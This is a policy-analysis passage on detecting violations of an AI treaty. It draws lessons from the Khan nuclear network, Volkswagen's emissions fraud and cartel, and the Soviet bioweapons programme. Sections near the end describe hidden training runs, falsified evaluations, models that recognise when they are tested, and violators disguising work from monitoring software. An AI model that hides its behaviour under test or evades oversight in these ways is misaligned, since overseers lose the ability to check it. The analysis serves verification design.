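SCOPE was a factory with about 30 permanent staff that made parts for cars and other machinery. Urs Tinner joined it as a consultant in April 2002. Whenever the workers finished a component, he took back the drawings, saying he was protecting trade secrets, and they believed him.

Malaysian police concluded that SCOPE's managers had known nothing. The finding deserves some caution, because the prime minister's son had a stake in the factory, according to the Taipei Times (2008). But it is plausible, because when the police showed photographs of the parts to Malaysian nuclear specialists, even they found it hard to confirm that the parts belonged to a centrifuge.

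Libya was the largest known customer. Tahir also told the police that he had shipped two containers of used centrifuges to Iran in 1994 or 1995, and that Iran had paid about $3 million in cash, carried in two briefcases. Khan also sold to North Korea, and Albright and Rietz write that his dealings there went beyond what Pakistan's government had approved. They believe he supplied Iran and Libya without the government's approval. Khan later claimed that he had followed orders throughout, which they find hard to believe.

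Khan, Tahir, the Tinners, Lerch and the South Africans each knew enough to expose Libya, the principal in this case, and none of them took orders from its government. They count as five independent parties, or four if the South Africans were effectively working for Lerch.

### From the first offer to Khan's confession

According to the IAEA, Khan first offered centrifuges to Libya in January 1984, but Libyan officials thought the technology too difficult for their country. Around 1990 they bought some information from him and decided they had overpaid. They tried again in 1995. In 1997 the network delivered 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for 200 more. After September 2000 Libya ordered 5,000 of a more advanced model and later doubled the order.

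Western governments picked up hints of Khan's sales throughout the 1980s and 1990s but did not stop him. In 1990 Jordan impounded goods that Friedrich Tinner had sent to Iraq's centrifuge programme. By early 2000, intelligence showed that Khan was at the centre of an international network and was discussing sales to countries of concern, according to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the Iraq war. A US presidential commission found in *Case Study*, the Libya chapter of its report on weapons intelligence, that American agencies had evidence by 2000 of centrifuge shipments bound for Libya.

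The United States then watched the network for about three years. *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (Tobey, 2017), an article in a CIA journal, quotes George Tenet, the agency's director at the time, on why it waited. He thought that acting on the first evidence would remove only part of the network and let the rest grow back. The CIA tried to limit the danger by keeping Khan under close surveillance. While it waited, according to the IAEA's dates, Libya obtained a precision workshop, documents on nuclear weapon design, most of its two tonnes of uranium gas and, from December 2002, large quantities of centrifuge parts.

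In March 2003, as the Iraq war began, Libya's intelligence chief and a son of its leader, Muammar Qadhafi, told Britain that they wanted to "clear the air" about the country's weapons. Talks continued into the autumn, but Libya resisted inspections. During the talks, the Tinners signed a contract with a CIA front company on 18 June, and SCOPE sent its last shipment to Dubai in August.

On 25 September Tenet showed Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, drawings that he said the CIA had stolen from Khan. About a week later the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship bound for Libya, stopped at the Italian port of Taranto with the agreement of Germany and Italy. Officials there removed five containers labelled as used machine parts. The containers held about 25,000 centrifuge parts, in boxes with SCOPE's logo.

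A British officer confronted the Libyans with the discovery on 7 October, and they agreed to let experts visit. During a second visit in December, the Libyans admitted to a nuclear weapons programme, and Libya publicly renounced it on the 19th. Khan confessed early in 2004. Pakistan pardoned him but kept him under house arrest for several years.

### Insiders, interception and the customer's change of side

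Inspectors needed a lead from inside the network, or from surveillance of it, to pick out five containers from the world's sea freight. Accounts differ on who provided it. Urs Tinner says he did, according to Inside Story. OODA Loop's *A Tale of Nuclear Proliferation*, a summary of press reporting, describes a CIA operation that had penetrated SCOPE's factory and used satellites to follow the cargo to Dubai. Both could be true, because Urs worked at the factory.

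The date of his recruitment is also uncertain. *The New York Times* reported that the CIA recruited Urs in 2000, that he brought in his father and brother, and that the agency paid the family $10 million over four years (Dawn's *Swiss family used to thwart N-supplies, says NYT*). But Friedrich told the Swiss court that he had made the first contact himself, and his answers implied that the work began in 2003. Albright's institute, the Institute for Science and International Security (2008), had earlier thought 2003 most likely too. If the work did begin in 2003, the intelligence the United States had in 2000 came from somebody else or from technical surveillance.

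The money is weak evidence for the later date. The judges traced 25.6 million francs to the Tinners, and all but 3.1 million of it came from Tahir. Ten million dollars was worth several times that remainder. But the CIA reportedly delivered some of its payments as cash in a suitcase, and the judges suspected the family of hiding funds.

Libya approached Britain before the seizure, so the seizure can't have prompted the talks. Libya had other reasons to negotiate, including economic isolation, the example of Iraq and poor progress with its centrifuges. But in six months of talks it had not admitted to buying centrifuges. The presidential commission calls the seized cargo "a critical factor" in Libya's decision to open its programmes.

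Libya then exposed much that the interception had missed. IAEA officials told the Arms Control Association that the search had missed another container of advanced parts on the *BBC China*. Tahir claimed that he had sent electrical equipment from Turkey to Libya two weeks after the interception without trouble. After December, Libya handed over its equipment and gave inspectors details of its payments to the network. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2006), these revelations forced a reluctant Musharraf to act against Khan.

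One party's confession could also lead another to correct its own. Libya first dated its dealings with Khan to 1995. It revised that date by about a decade after members of the network told the IAEA a different story, according to the Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History*.

Intelligence therefore seems to have made the seizure possible. The seizure pushed Libya into a full admission, which brought down the rest of the network. Libya, the principal, made the fullest confession, though American antitrust rules would probably have excluded it from leniency. A treaty that let a violating state confess could require full disclosure and removal of the equipment before any reward, as the United States and Britain did with Libya.

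### Recruiting a supplier

A leniency programme publishes its terms and waits for a conspirator to accept them, whereas an intelligence agency can choose a participant, approach him in secret, and use threats or money. Albright's institute believed the CIA had pressured the Tinners. The Swiss judges thought the family had acted mainly because they feared refusing the Americans and wanted money, at a time when Tahir was slow to pay. In the earlier model of a company deciding whether to stay silent, the yearly income b had fallen, the risk p had risen, and there was now a reward R of at least $1 million.

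A supplier recruited by an intelligence agency can keep taking part and report what happens next, whereas a company that receives leniency normally has to stop. *The New York Times* reported that the Tinners also helped the CIA sabotage equipment for Libya and Iran. But the agency has to tolerate some of the supplier's crimes in the meantime. Inside Story cites a European intelligence official who said that Urs persuaded his relatives to keep supplying Khan while they informed on him.

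Paid informers may also withhold information from the agency. The Institute for Science and International Security believes that the Tinners never told the CIA about the nuclear weapon designs they held. A company that withheld something comparable from a leniency authority would risk losing its immunity, so it has a reason to be candid that a paid informer may lack.

Secretly recruiting an informant also can't start a race among the other conspirators to report first. Lerch had no reason to hurry to the authorities if he didn't know that the Tinners had talked. The government that recruits the informant may also keep the information to itself. Tenet often briefed only the president on the Khan operation, and a treaty member with a source inside a hosting company might be just as unwilling to share what it learned.

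Treaty inspectors could combine the two methods by offering the published leniency terms to a supplier they suspected. The supplier would learn that it was more likely to be caught, and the other members would already have agreed to honor the terms.

### Why no supplier confessed unprompted

The Tinners admitted that they had known as early as 1998 or 1999 that they were helping Libya's nuclear weapons effort. The judges asked why the Tinners had not told Swiss or American authorities much sooner and found their answers unconvincing.

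It is not very surprising that the silence lasted so long. If five parties each had a 2 per cent chance a year of confessing, as in earlier examples, the chance that at least one confessed within five years would be only about 40 per cent. Personal ties probably made a confession even less likely. Friedrich Tinner had dealt with Khan since the 1970s and had brought his sons into the business.

The suppliers also had little to fear from the law. Albright and Rietz write that before 2003 the Tinners could break Swiss law freely. Even after the network was exposed, Lerch served only two years of a five-and-a-half-year sentence. Two of his South African partners, Gerhard Wisser and Daniel Geiges, were sentenced to up to 18 years but spent five years mostly under house arrest. Half a dozen of Khan's main associates never faced trial. Other suppliers had nothing to confess because their parts looked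 like ordinary components for oil drilling or water treatment.

A supplier who wanted to confess had no obvious authority to approach. The network used businesses in 13 countries, and no authority had publicly offered immunity for exposing it. In Malaysia, even a manufacturer that knew what the parts were for might not have needed immunity, because the country's nuclear law did not control those parts.

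Pakistan was even less likely to expose the network. Khan was a national hero there, and Musharraf was wary of crossing him, though he had had suspicions since at least 2001. The Carnegie Endowment argues that American sanctions on Pakistan from 1990 cut off contacts that might have helped to uncover Khan's sales. Pakistan could protect Khan at home, but it had no authority over his suppliers in Europe. The Soviet Union, by contrast, controlled every part of its secret biological weapons programme.

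After Libya confessed, some suppliers were afraid but still did not go to the authorities. Arms Control Wonk's *Urs Tinner* (2006) reproduces text messages between Wisser and another accused South African middleman, Johan Meyer. One reads "They fed us to the dogs." The other, "The bird must be destroyed, feathers and all", suggests that they considered destroying evidence. A published offer of leniency might have given them a better option, at least if it still applied after Libya had confessed.

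### What happened to those who talked

In February 2004 the Malaysian police report named the Tinners as members of the network. Switzerland was already opening an investigation. Swiss authorities arrested Urs in 2004 and Marco in 2005, and held both for years because they feared the two would flee, perhaps with the CIA's help. Urs spent 50 months in custody and Marco 41, according to Deutsche Welle (2012). Albright and Rietz give Marco's time as 2.4 years, possibly a typo for 3.4, which would match the 41 months.

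The two brothers therefore spent longer in custody than most others in the network who had never helped any government. Their father, whom the judges regarded as the ringleader, spent five months in custody. Tahir, who told the Malaysian police much of the story, spent four years in a Malaysian prison without charge.

The CIA's protection did little for the Tinners in Switzerland. The Arms Control Association notes that Swiss law forbids this kind of work for a foreign intelligence agency, so their cooperation was itself an offence, though prosecutors did not charge them with it. American officials lobbied for them. An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (2011) argues that the United States also wanted to protect six CIA officers from prosecution and to hide how many nuclear secrets Khan had put on the market.

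On 14 November 2007 the Swiss cabinet secretly ordered the destruction of everything that police had seized from the Tinners, including nuclear weapon designs. According to Albright and Rietz, officials destroyed about 900,000 computer files. *Fall Tinner* (2009), a report by a parliamentary committee, the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, judged the decision disproportionate. The justice ministry had known about the designs for 16 months, and nobody had identified a specific threat that required destroying them. The United States had suggested giving the designs to a nuclear-armed state, with continued access for Swiss prosecutors, but the cabinet never discussed this.

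The destruction also failed. In December 2008 a prosecutor came across 39 forgotten binders of copies in his own office's archive, according to the parliamentary committees' annual report, *Jahresbericht 2009* (2010). More copies existed in courts and abroad, and prosecutors rebuilt their case. A treaty that required a violator to delete a banned model could face the same problem, since even a cooperative government searching its own offices for paper and files it had catalogued missed copies.

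In September 2012 the court accepted a plea bargain under which none of the three served any more time. Jordans and Keaten report in *Court finds 3 Swiss guilty of aiding nuclear ring* that their work for the CIA counted in their favour in the bargain. The judges gave that work little weight because the Tinners had refused to explain what they had done.

Libya did better at first. The United States lifted most economic sanctions and unfroze Libyan assets. But in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Qadhafi, and other governments may remember that when they are offered a reward for disarming. Libya had not been fully honest either, since its next government found several hundred chemical munitions that Qadhafi had hidden.

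### Centrifuge parts and AI chips

The Khan network could replace most of its manufacturers. Tahir first planned to make the aluminium parts in Turkey but then moved the work to Malaysia, where a small factory with ordinary machine tools was enough. An AI developer has far fewer alternatives to Nvidia and TSMC. Treaty inspectors could watch those companies much more closely than anyone could watch every workshop with a lathe.

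AI chips are also easier to recognise than centrifuge parts. SCOPE's workers did not know what they were making, and its parts could be identified only alongside others from the same machine. A register of aluminium tubes would therefore not work, but a chip register is practical because a dealer in H100s knows exactly what they are. Boxes with SCOPE's logo helped lead investigators to its factory, but a chip register would not depend on such carelessness.

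On the other hand, a shipment of chips is useful by itself, unlike a shipment of centrifuge parts. Libya never received the rotating parts of its advanced centrifuges, so the thousands of casings and flanges it had bought could not enrich any uranium. A developer that receives half of its smuggled chips can still train a model, though more slowly. Stopping one supplier could cripple a centrifuge plant, but inspectors would have to intercept most of the chips to prevent a small training run.

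Chips are harder to trace than centrifuge parts because they are easier to resell. Centrifuge parts have few buyers, and when the network stopped taking the Tinners' goods, the family sold some of them to the CIA. These included specialised valves, worth up to 2,000 francs each, from an order of 1,500. A chip dealer whose customer failed to pay could sell to thousands of lawful companies, so he would depend less on the conspiracy and be less tempted by an intelligence agency's offer. Each resale also adds an owner between the factory and the violator, and some of those owners will be honest people who know nothing about the violation.

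The pace of the work differs even more. Libya spent years assembling a centrifuge plant and gave up before finishing it, so the CIA could watch for three years and still stop the programme in time. A small banned training run can be over in twelve days, so an agency that waited to identify every supplier would probably act only after the developer had its model.

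## A violation inside one company: forbidden AI research and the Volkswagen precedent

Libya needed foreign suppliers because it could not build a centrifuge plant alone. A leading AI developer already has chips, buildings and researchers, so it could break a treaty in several ways without asking another company for help. Its chip maker and power company would have supplied it for lawful work, so they would have no violation of their own to report.

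### Breaches that need no accomplice

The last column of this table is an inference from the nature of the work.

| Breach | What it would take | Who would have to know |
|---|---|---|
| Banned research | A few researchers and perhaps eight chips | The researchers, and anyone who reads their code |
| Undeclared run on a declared cluster | Time on machines that inspectors already know about | The researchers and whoever schedules the machines |
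| False test results | Control over how a model is tested or reported | The testers and whoever signs the report |
| Secret internal use of a model | A trained model and enough chips to run it | The people who give it work and see the results |

Another company might still learn of the violation. If the developer rents its cluster from a host, the host could notice an unreported run. If the treaty required outside firms to do the testing, the developer would have to fool or corrupt them.

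Secret internal use could be the hardest of these to notice. The MIRI draft would let companies keep serving existing models to customers, so a developer could secretly use one of those models to improve AI, which the treaty would forbid, while its computers appeared to be serving customers as usual.

### Why banned research leaves little trace

Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) asks how governments could verify compliance with a ban on AI research, without settling which research the ban should cover. It cites Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), which examined the technical improvements behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett found that developers had made about half of these improvements with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or around 10²¹ operations.

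Eight H100s perform 10²¹ operations in about 35 hours at the speed assumed earlier. They fit in one server and cost about $250,000 at the MIRI draft's prices. The draft requires registration only above 16 chips and approval only above 10²² operations, so the experiment would be within both limits and would break the treaty only because of its purpose. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster this small.

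The other half of the improvements took more computing power. People in the industry report that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones, and some of the most important improvements behave differently at large scale. A violator with a promising idea would therefore eventually want a big cluster, and inspectors would be monitoring most of those. Scher recommends that inspectors review the code of training runs on monitored clusters for new methods. The review could stop a developer from using a discovery on those clusters, but not from making it or passing it to someone with a secret cluster.

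Researchers also usually write down their ideas and results, so searching their files could expose forbidden work. But inspectors would need to know whose files to search. Scher thinks it is reasonable to estimate that tens of thousands of people matter to frontier AI. He expects that making the research a crime would cut the total effort to 1 to 10 per cent of what it was, though he calls this speculative. If there were 30,000 such researchers and 1 per cent carried on, those 300 people could form dozens of small secret teams.

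### How Volkswagen cheated the test

The best-documented precedent for a breach inside one company is Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. In 2006, its engineers could not design a diesel engine for the American market that met new limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful exhaust gases, and still appealed to enough buyers. So they wrote software that recognised the official laboratory test. The car cleaned its exhaust properly during the test and much less on the road.

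In its plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice, Volkswagen admitted that some of its engineers had objected. In the autumn of 2006, with their supervisors' support, junior engineers took their concerns to a head of engine development. He decided to go ahead and told those present, in effect, not to get caught. In 2012, engineers suspected that the software was damaging cars on the road and explained the problem to two senior managers. Each manager told them to destroy the document describing how the software worked. Some employees raised concerns again before a manager approved an improved version of the software in April 2013.

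No public account shows any of these engineers going to a regulator at the time. The exposure began in March 2014, when West Virginia University published a study for the International Council on Clean Transportation, an environmental research group. Researchers had measured the exhaust of three diesel cars on the road, and the two Volkswagens among them emitted up to about 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

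Californian and federal officials began asking questions and running tests of their own. Volkswagen managers decided to conceal the software while appearing to cooperate. In August 2015, a Volkswagen employee disobeyed his superiors and told Californian officials that the cars treated their exhaust differently in tests, and the company admitted the cheating the next month. The US Environmental Protection Agency issued a notice of violation on 18 September 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service. Volkswagen had reportedly installed the software in 11 million vehicles worldwide. An insider helped to expose the fraud, but only after outsiders had found the discrepancy and officials had spent more than a year pursuing it.

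The U.S. Department of Justice's January 2017 press release, *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, lists a $2.8 billion criminal fine and $1.5 billion in civil settlements, for about 590,000 cars sold in the United States. Prosecutors also charged six executives and employees. Earlier settlements had cost Volkswagen $15.7 billion.

The official test failed because regulators had published its exact driving pattern, which the software could recognise. AI inspectors could make a similar mistake. Scher warns that AI models are increasingly able to detect when they are being tested, and that current evaluation methods handle this poorly. Inspectors would need tests that the developer could not predict. They would also need access to the model. While anyone can buy a car and drive it with measuring equipment on board, outsiders cannot test a model that its developer keeps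 secret.

### Volkswagen's suppliers

Employees of a Berlin engineering firm, which the plea agreement calls Company A, helped Volkswagen create the software. Volkswagen owned half of Company A and was its largest customer, so the firm was hardly independent.

Bosch, a much larger company, supplied engine control units to several carmakers from 2008. German prosecutors said the units' software contained some prohibited functions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019). They fined Bosch €90 million in May 2019, and Bosch did not appeal. The offence was negligence in quality control, according to DW's *Bosch pays 90-million-euro fine over diesel scandal* (2019), so the fine doesn't show that Bosch's management joined the fraud. Bosch was more like a cloud host that fails to ask what its customer is doing.

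The fraud was essentially Volkswagen's, with help from a dependent contractor and a supplier that should have been more careful. Neither company had an offer like antitrust leniency, which would have given it immunity for being the first to report Volkswagen.

### The cartel over cleaner exhaust

During the same years, Volkswagen was also colluding with its competitors. Many diesel cars inject a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust to break down nitrogen oxides. A bigger AdBlue tank lets a car clean its exhaust more thoroughly or go longer between refills. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required, but they agreed on tank sizes and how far cars could drive between refills to avoid competing on cleaning.

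The European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), a letter from its competition department, dates the collusion from 25 June 2009 to 1 October 2014. It lists five carmakers, but Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche belonged to one group, so there were effectively three parties.

The Commission announced its decision on 8 July 2021. EACCNY's *Antitrust*, a chamber of commerce's copy of the press release, gives these figures.

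| Party | Reduction for confessing | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Daimler | 100% | None, instead of about €727 million |
| Volkswagen group | 45% | €502.4 million |
| BMW | None | €372.8 million |

The Commission's investigation began with Daimler's application for leniency. Only press reports give the date of that application. According to the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a German newspaper cited in OCCRP's *EU Investigating Five German Carmakers For Economic Cartel*, Daimler went to the Commission in 2014 and Volkswagen in July 2016. Deutsche Welle gives the same date for Volkswagen but says only that Daimler came "significantly sooner".

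German investigators had found the first signs of the cartel on 23 June 2016, according to a newspaper report quoted in a question in the Bundestag. If these dates are right, Volkswagen confessed within weeks, as Motta and Polo's model would predict. It still saved at least €400 million by being the second company to confess.

Daimler's confession is harder to explain, because it apparently came about two years before the authorities found anything. Daimler may have feared that one of its partners would confess first, and it had a recent example of what that could cost. The Commission was already investigating a cartel of truck makers that MAN, a Volkswagen subsidiary, had revealed. *EU Hits Daimler and Others With Record $3.2 Billion Cartel Fine* (Meyer, 2016) reports that MAN eventually paid nothing, while Daimler was fined just over €1 billion. Nobody outside Daimler knows how much this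 example influenced its managers.

Despite Daimler's full immunity, customers could still sue it for damages, according to a legal commentary from Wolters Kluwer. The same commentary describes the EU's leniency programme as having been in "hibernation", so Daimler's decision may not be typical of European companies.

### The limits of the comparison

Volkswagen took part in both the cartel and the fraud, which involved closely related technology and overlapped in time. It reported the cartel but hid the software until regulators had almost proved the fraud. Either of its two partners in the cartel could have confessed first, whereas it had no independent partner in the fraud that clearly knew about it. We would expect this difference if leniency depends on independent parties.

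But the law also differed. Daimler was assured of immunity under European antitrust law, whereas a company that revealed the software to American regulators had no such assurance. The offer of immunity may have mattered more than the number of parties. The Super Micro scheme and the Khan network both involved several independent parties without a clear offer of immunity, and as far as the public record shows, nobody in either confessed before the authorities had a lead. To separate the two explanations, we would also need cases in which a lone violator could get full immunity, which governments rarely offer.

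The offences also differed in how easily outsiders could discover them. Researchers could measure a Volkswagen's exhaust, but measuring a car couldn't show that its maker had agreed with competitors on the size of its tank. The two cases illustrate the rule but can't show how often it holds, since both are known only because somebody exposed them. Other cartels may have kept quiet, and other companies may have cheated alone and reported themselves with little publicity.

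Daimler's confession did not expose Volkswagen's software either. The Commission found no sign that the carmakers had coordinated their use of illegal software, so Daimler may not have known about Volkswagen's. If Daimler did confess in 2014, the Commission heard about the collusion over exhaust cleaning possibly a year or more before Volkswagen's fraud became public. Similarly, if two AI developers colluded to weaken a safety test, one could reveal the agreement without knowing that the other was also doing banned research.

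### How many employees would know

When no other company can confess to a violation, only the developer's own staff can. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the technical papers on three well-known models. The last two columns of this table apply the formula and the two leak rates from Grimes's study of conspiracies, assuming that everyone listed knows about a violation.

| Group | Core contributors | All contributors | Chance of exposure in three years, lower leak rate | Higher leak rate |
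|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 85 | 287 | 0.4% | 18% |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 222 | 529 | 0.6% | 31% |
| Gemini (Google DeepMind) | 712 | 1,254 | 1.5% | 55% |
| A hypothetical small team | – | 10 | 0.01% | 0.7% |

The three companies defined "contributor" differently, so the counts don't show that Gemini needed four times as many people as GPT-4. The counts probably also leave out people who could report some violations, such as builders, maintenance staff, suppliers' employees and product teams. The GPT-4 count excludes Microsoft's staff, although Microsoft helped design the infrastructure for training the model.

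The bigger problem for a treaty is that these people built complete commercial models, while a narrow violation could involve far fewer people. Two or three researchers could test a banned idea on eight chips. An undeclared run might also need someone to alter the cluster's records. One person could falsify test results by choosing which ones to report, if nobody else compared them with the originals. A state or company worried about leaks could also select a small group and watch it closely, which Baker and colleagues consider a weakness of any method that relies on staff.

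Volkswagen shows that a larger group can keep quiet too. One of the managers who knew about the software supervised about 10,000 employees, but it is unclear how many of them knew. If 50 people at the company had known for the roughly eight years before the road tests, the chance that one of them would expose the fraud in that time would have been only about 9 per cent, even at Grimes's higher rate.

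### What would make an employee talk

Volkswagen's engineers did complain, but to managers who wanted the project to continue. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors meet a developer's employees regularly and in person, so that the employer can't easily stop them from speaking. Inspectors would have to meet enough employees to hide which ones had spoken up.

Scher proposes that at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that their company is doing no banned research. A company hiding such research would then have to bring more people into the conspiracy, and each of them would have a false statement to answer for. He admits this would not work against a highly competent violator. Volkswagen's fraud continued even though its representatives signed statements of compliance each time the company applied for approval.

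Money might persuade some employees to report violations. Scher's model is the whistleblower programme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The same share of Volkswagen's $4.3 billion in penalties would have been $430 million to $1.3 billion. An AI researcher with valuable shares in his employer might need a reward on that scale. But a developer protected by its own government might never pay a fine, so a treaty would need another source of money for rewards. Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which could matter more than money in a country that protects the developer.

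Employees who took part in a violation have another reason to keep quiet, because reporting it could send them to prison even if it earned them a reward. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the engineer Liang admitted that he had helped to design Volkswagen's software from about 2006, but he did so in a plea agreement after regulators had exposed it. American antitrust policy lets individuals apply for leniency on their own, and an AI treaty could offer the same to the first employee to report a secret project. Five engineers who each feared that another would report first might then behave somewhat like five colluding companies, though they would have less freedom because they share an employer that can dismiss them. A large developer could also afford to buy a small group's loyalty, for example by paying each of ten engineers an extra $1 million a year.

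Current laws only partly protect employees who report violations at AI companies. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) prohibits developers of frontier models from punishing employees who report a catastrophic risk or a breach of the act, but it covers only those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A researcher working on a banned algorithm might not be covered and would then have to rely on the state's general protection for employees who report lawbreaking. An employee who had done the banned research himself would need immunity as well as protection from dismissal. And until a treaty becomes part of national law, the research it forbids is not an offence that anyone can report.

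### When AI systems do the research

Developers are trying to automate much of their own research, which could reduce the number of people who know about a violation. People still play an important part in the work, but Scher thinks AI's share will probably grow substantially within several years. He writes that by the time a treaty took effect, AI systems would probably be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it.

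The effect on secrecy might be small at first. Suppose AI systems took over a quarter of the work and a developer could cut its staff to match. A secret team of ten would shrink to seven or eight, and its chance of exposure over three years, at the higher leak rate, would fall from 0.7 to about 0.5 per cent. If AI systems could do nine-tenths of the work, one person might be enough, with no colleague to report them. Scher expects that a violator will need only computing power once AI systems can do research without human experts, which is partly why he considers secret data centres the hardest problem for inspectors.

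Some insiders would probably remain. Baker and colleagues expect companies to keep people as leaders, data-centre maintenance staff and supervisors of AI systems. But maintenance staff may know nothing about the research, and leaders are the least likely to report it. AI agents doing research also need chips to run on, so a project that replaced people with thousands of them would be easier to find by its hardware. A smaller project might escape notice, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, and some smaller models run on consumer machines.

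Automation could also make monitoring easier. Inspectors could use software to check what AI systems write and which experiments they run. Scher thinks this would raise fewer legal and moral objections than watching human researchers. The software would work only on chips that inspectors already monitored, and a violator might disguise the work to fool it.

Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train AIs that do engineering work to refuse banned work and report it. A violator could skip or undo this training, but whoever decided to do so would know about the violation and could report it. At a small company, that person might be the founder, and nobody else would need to know.

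## A state that controls every link: the Soviet bioweapons programme and China's AI supply chain

A company that breaks a treaty alone has to hide the violation from its own government. If the government wants the violation, it can order everyone else in the supply chain to keep quiet. The Soviet Union did this with germ weapons. In April 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and producing them. It then secretly built the world's largest programme to make them, according to GAO's *Biological Weapons* (2000), a report by the US Congress's audit office.

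### Biopreparat

Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian biotechnology. According to Davis's *Nuclear blindness* (1999), the Politburo, the Communist Party's highest committee, created it in 1973 and 1974. It had 52 sites, and civilian work never made up much more than 15 per cent of the activity at any of them. Davis thinks Biopreparat probably employed at least 50,000 people at its height, with another 15,000 at the Ministry of Defence's own facilities. Ken Alibek, formerly Biopreparat's first deputy director, told the US Congress in *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations* (1998) that he had been responsible for about 32,000 employees at 40 facilities, and that the whole programme involved more than 60,000 people. The two totals for the whole programme are close, so the accounts may differ mainly in which sites they count as Biopreparat's.

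These people formally worked for many organisations. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and factories, which operated under the cover of Biopreparat, the Academy of Sciences and two ministries. But the party decided who could run them. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, describes the nomenklatura, a list of posts that required the party's approval. The Central Committee's secretariat approved institute directors, regional committees approved laboratory heads, and local committees approved even librarians.

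In every institute, two departments of the KGB, the Soviet security service, kept the records and controlled all communications, according to lecture slides from the University of Maryland (2019). A director who wanted to confess on the institute's behalf would therefore have needed permission from the state, which was itself the violator.

Most employees were told either that their institute did civilian work or that it was developing defences against germ weapons. Only those with a special clearance were told that it was making the weapons. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, 30 of the 4,200 staff had that clearance. Igor Domaradsky, a senior Biopreparat scientist, scoffed at the idea that the others could not guess.

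Even those who knew may not have thought they were breaking a treaty. KGB officers told them that the United States was doing the same work. *Pravda*, the party newspaper, reported that the convention had come into force but did not print its first two articles, which contain the ban and the duty to destroy existing stocks. Biopreparat's scientists later claimed nobody had told them about the convention.

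### What two defectors revealed

The convention provided for no routine inspections, because American and Soviet negotiators had removed the verification measures from Britain's draft, so other countries had to rely on clues. One of the best was a 1979 anthrax outbreak just downwind of a military facility in the city of Sverdlovsk. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* recounts that Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat and refused to let independent scientists investigate. Western governments suspected a weapons accident for the next ten years but could not prove it.

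Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in late October 1989. Zilinskas dates the defection to March, but Hoffman's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) and The Spectator (1993) both put it late in the year. Pasechnik described a huge network of institutes and its work on genetically engineered germs. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the programme was ten times as large as British and American intelligence had estimated.

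In Hoffman's collection of Kremlin documents, the closest any Soviet organisation comes to confessing is a draft that the Foreign Ministry circulated to 15 people in January 1990. It suggested that the government tell the West it was investigating the Sverdlovsk outbreak and offer to exchange some information. The defence minister objected on 10 January, and the next day a deputy foreign minister, Viktor Karpov, withdrew the wording. Two Central Committee officials complained that Karpov had "no right to disclose" information about biological weapons.

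That May, Britain and the United States protested privately. When Alibek brought Karpov the draft reply, Karpov told him that "none of what is written here is true", according to the Maryland slides. The foreign minister then assured his American counterpart that the Soviet Union had no biological weapons. British and American experts first visited in January 1991 and left more suspicious.

Alibek defected in the autumn of 1992. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, had admitted the programme and banned it. Alibek had been senior enough to describe all of it, including stockpiles of hundreds of tons of anthrax. He also said the Soviet side had covered up evidence during the 1991 visits. Davis writes that after Alibek defected, Britain and the United States were certain enough of continuing offensive work to challenge Russia openly about it as late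 as 1993.

Pasechnik defected 14 and a half years after the convention came into force. If the programme employed 60,000 people throughout, his was one disclosure in about 870,000 person-years, roughly a quarter of the lower leak rate in Grimes's study of conspiracies. If only one in 140 of them knew the truth, as at Vector, the rate was about 1.6 disclosures per 10,000 person-years, or two-thirds of Grimes's higher rate. The secret may therefore have lasted mainly because few people fully knew it and those who did had great trouble leaving the country.

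No institute confessed in that time. If the 52 sites had been independent parties, each with the 2 per cent yearly chance of confessing from earlier examples, the chance of them all staying silent would have been about one in four million. For a single party it would have been 75 per cent. At any plausible yearly chance of confessing, 52 truly independent organisations would have been unlikely to all stay silent for so long. Leniency would have made no difference to Pasechnik either, because he needed a country that would take him in.

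### Who supplies a Chinese AI project

China has the most complete AI supply chain outside the United States and its allies. There is no AI treaty for it to break, but we can consider how many independent parties a secret project there would need if the government wanted one. The ownership column in this table covers only the largest companies.

| Link | Main Chinese suppliers | Owners | What still comes from abroad |
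|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Huawei, Cambricon | Huawei says its employees own it; Cambricon has public shareholders | A stock of silicon made in Taiwan |
| Manufacture | SMIC, and Huawei's own factories | State investors are SMIC's largest shareholders | Lithography and other machines |
| Memory | CXMT | State and local-government funds, among others | Stockpiled and smuggled memory |
| Electricity | State Grid, China Southern Power Grid | The central government | Very little |
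| Clouds | Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei, China Telecom | Private, except China Telecom | Nvidia chips |
| Laboratories | DeepSeek, Alibaba and others | Mostly private | Nvidia chips, including some in rented data centres |

Huawei appears in the table three times and also trains its own models, so a project inside Huawei would involve fewer companies than the one at Abilene, even without help from the state.

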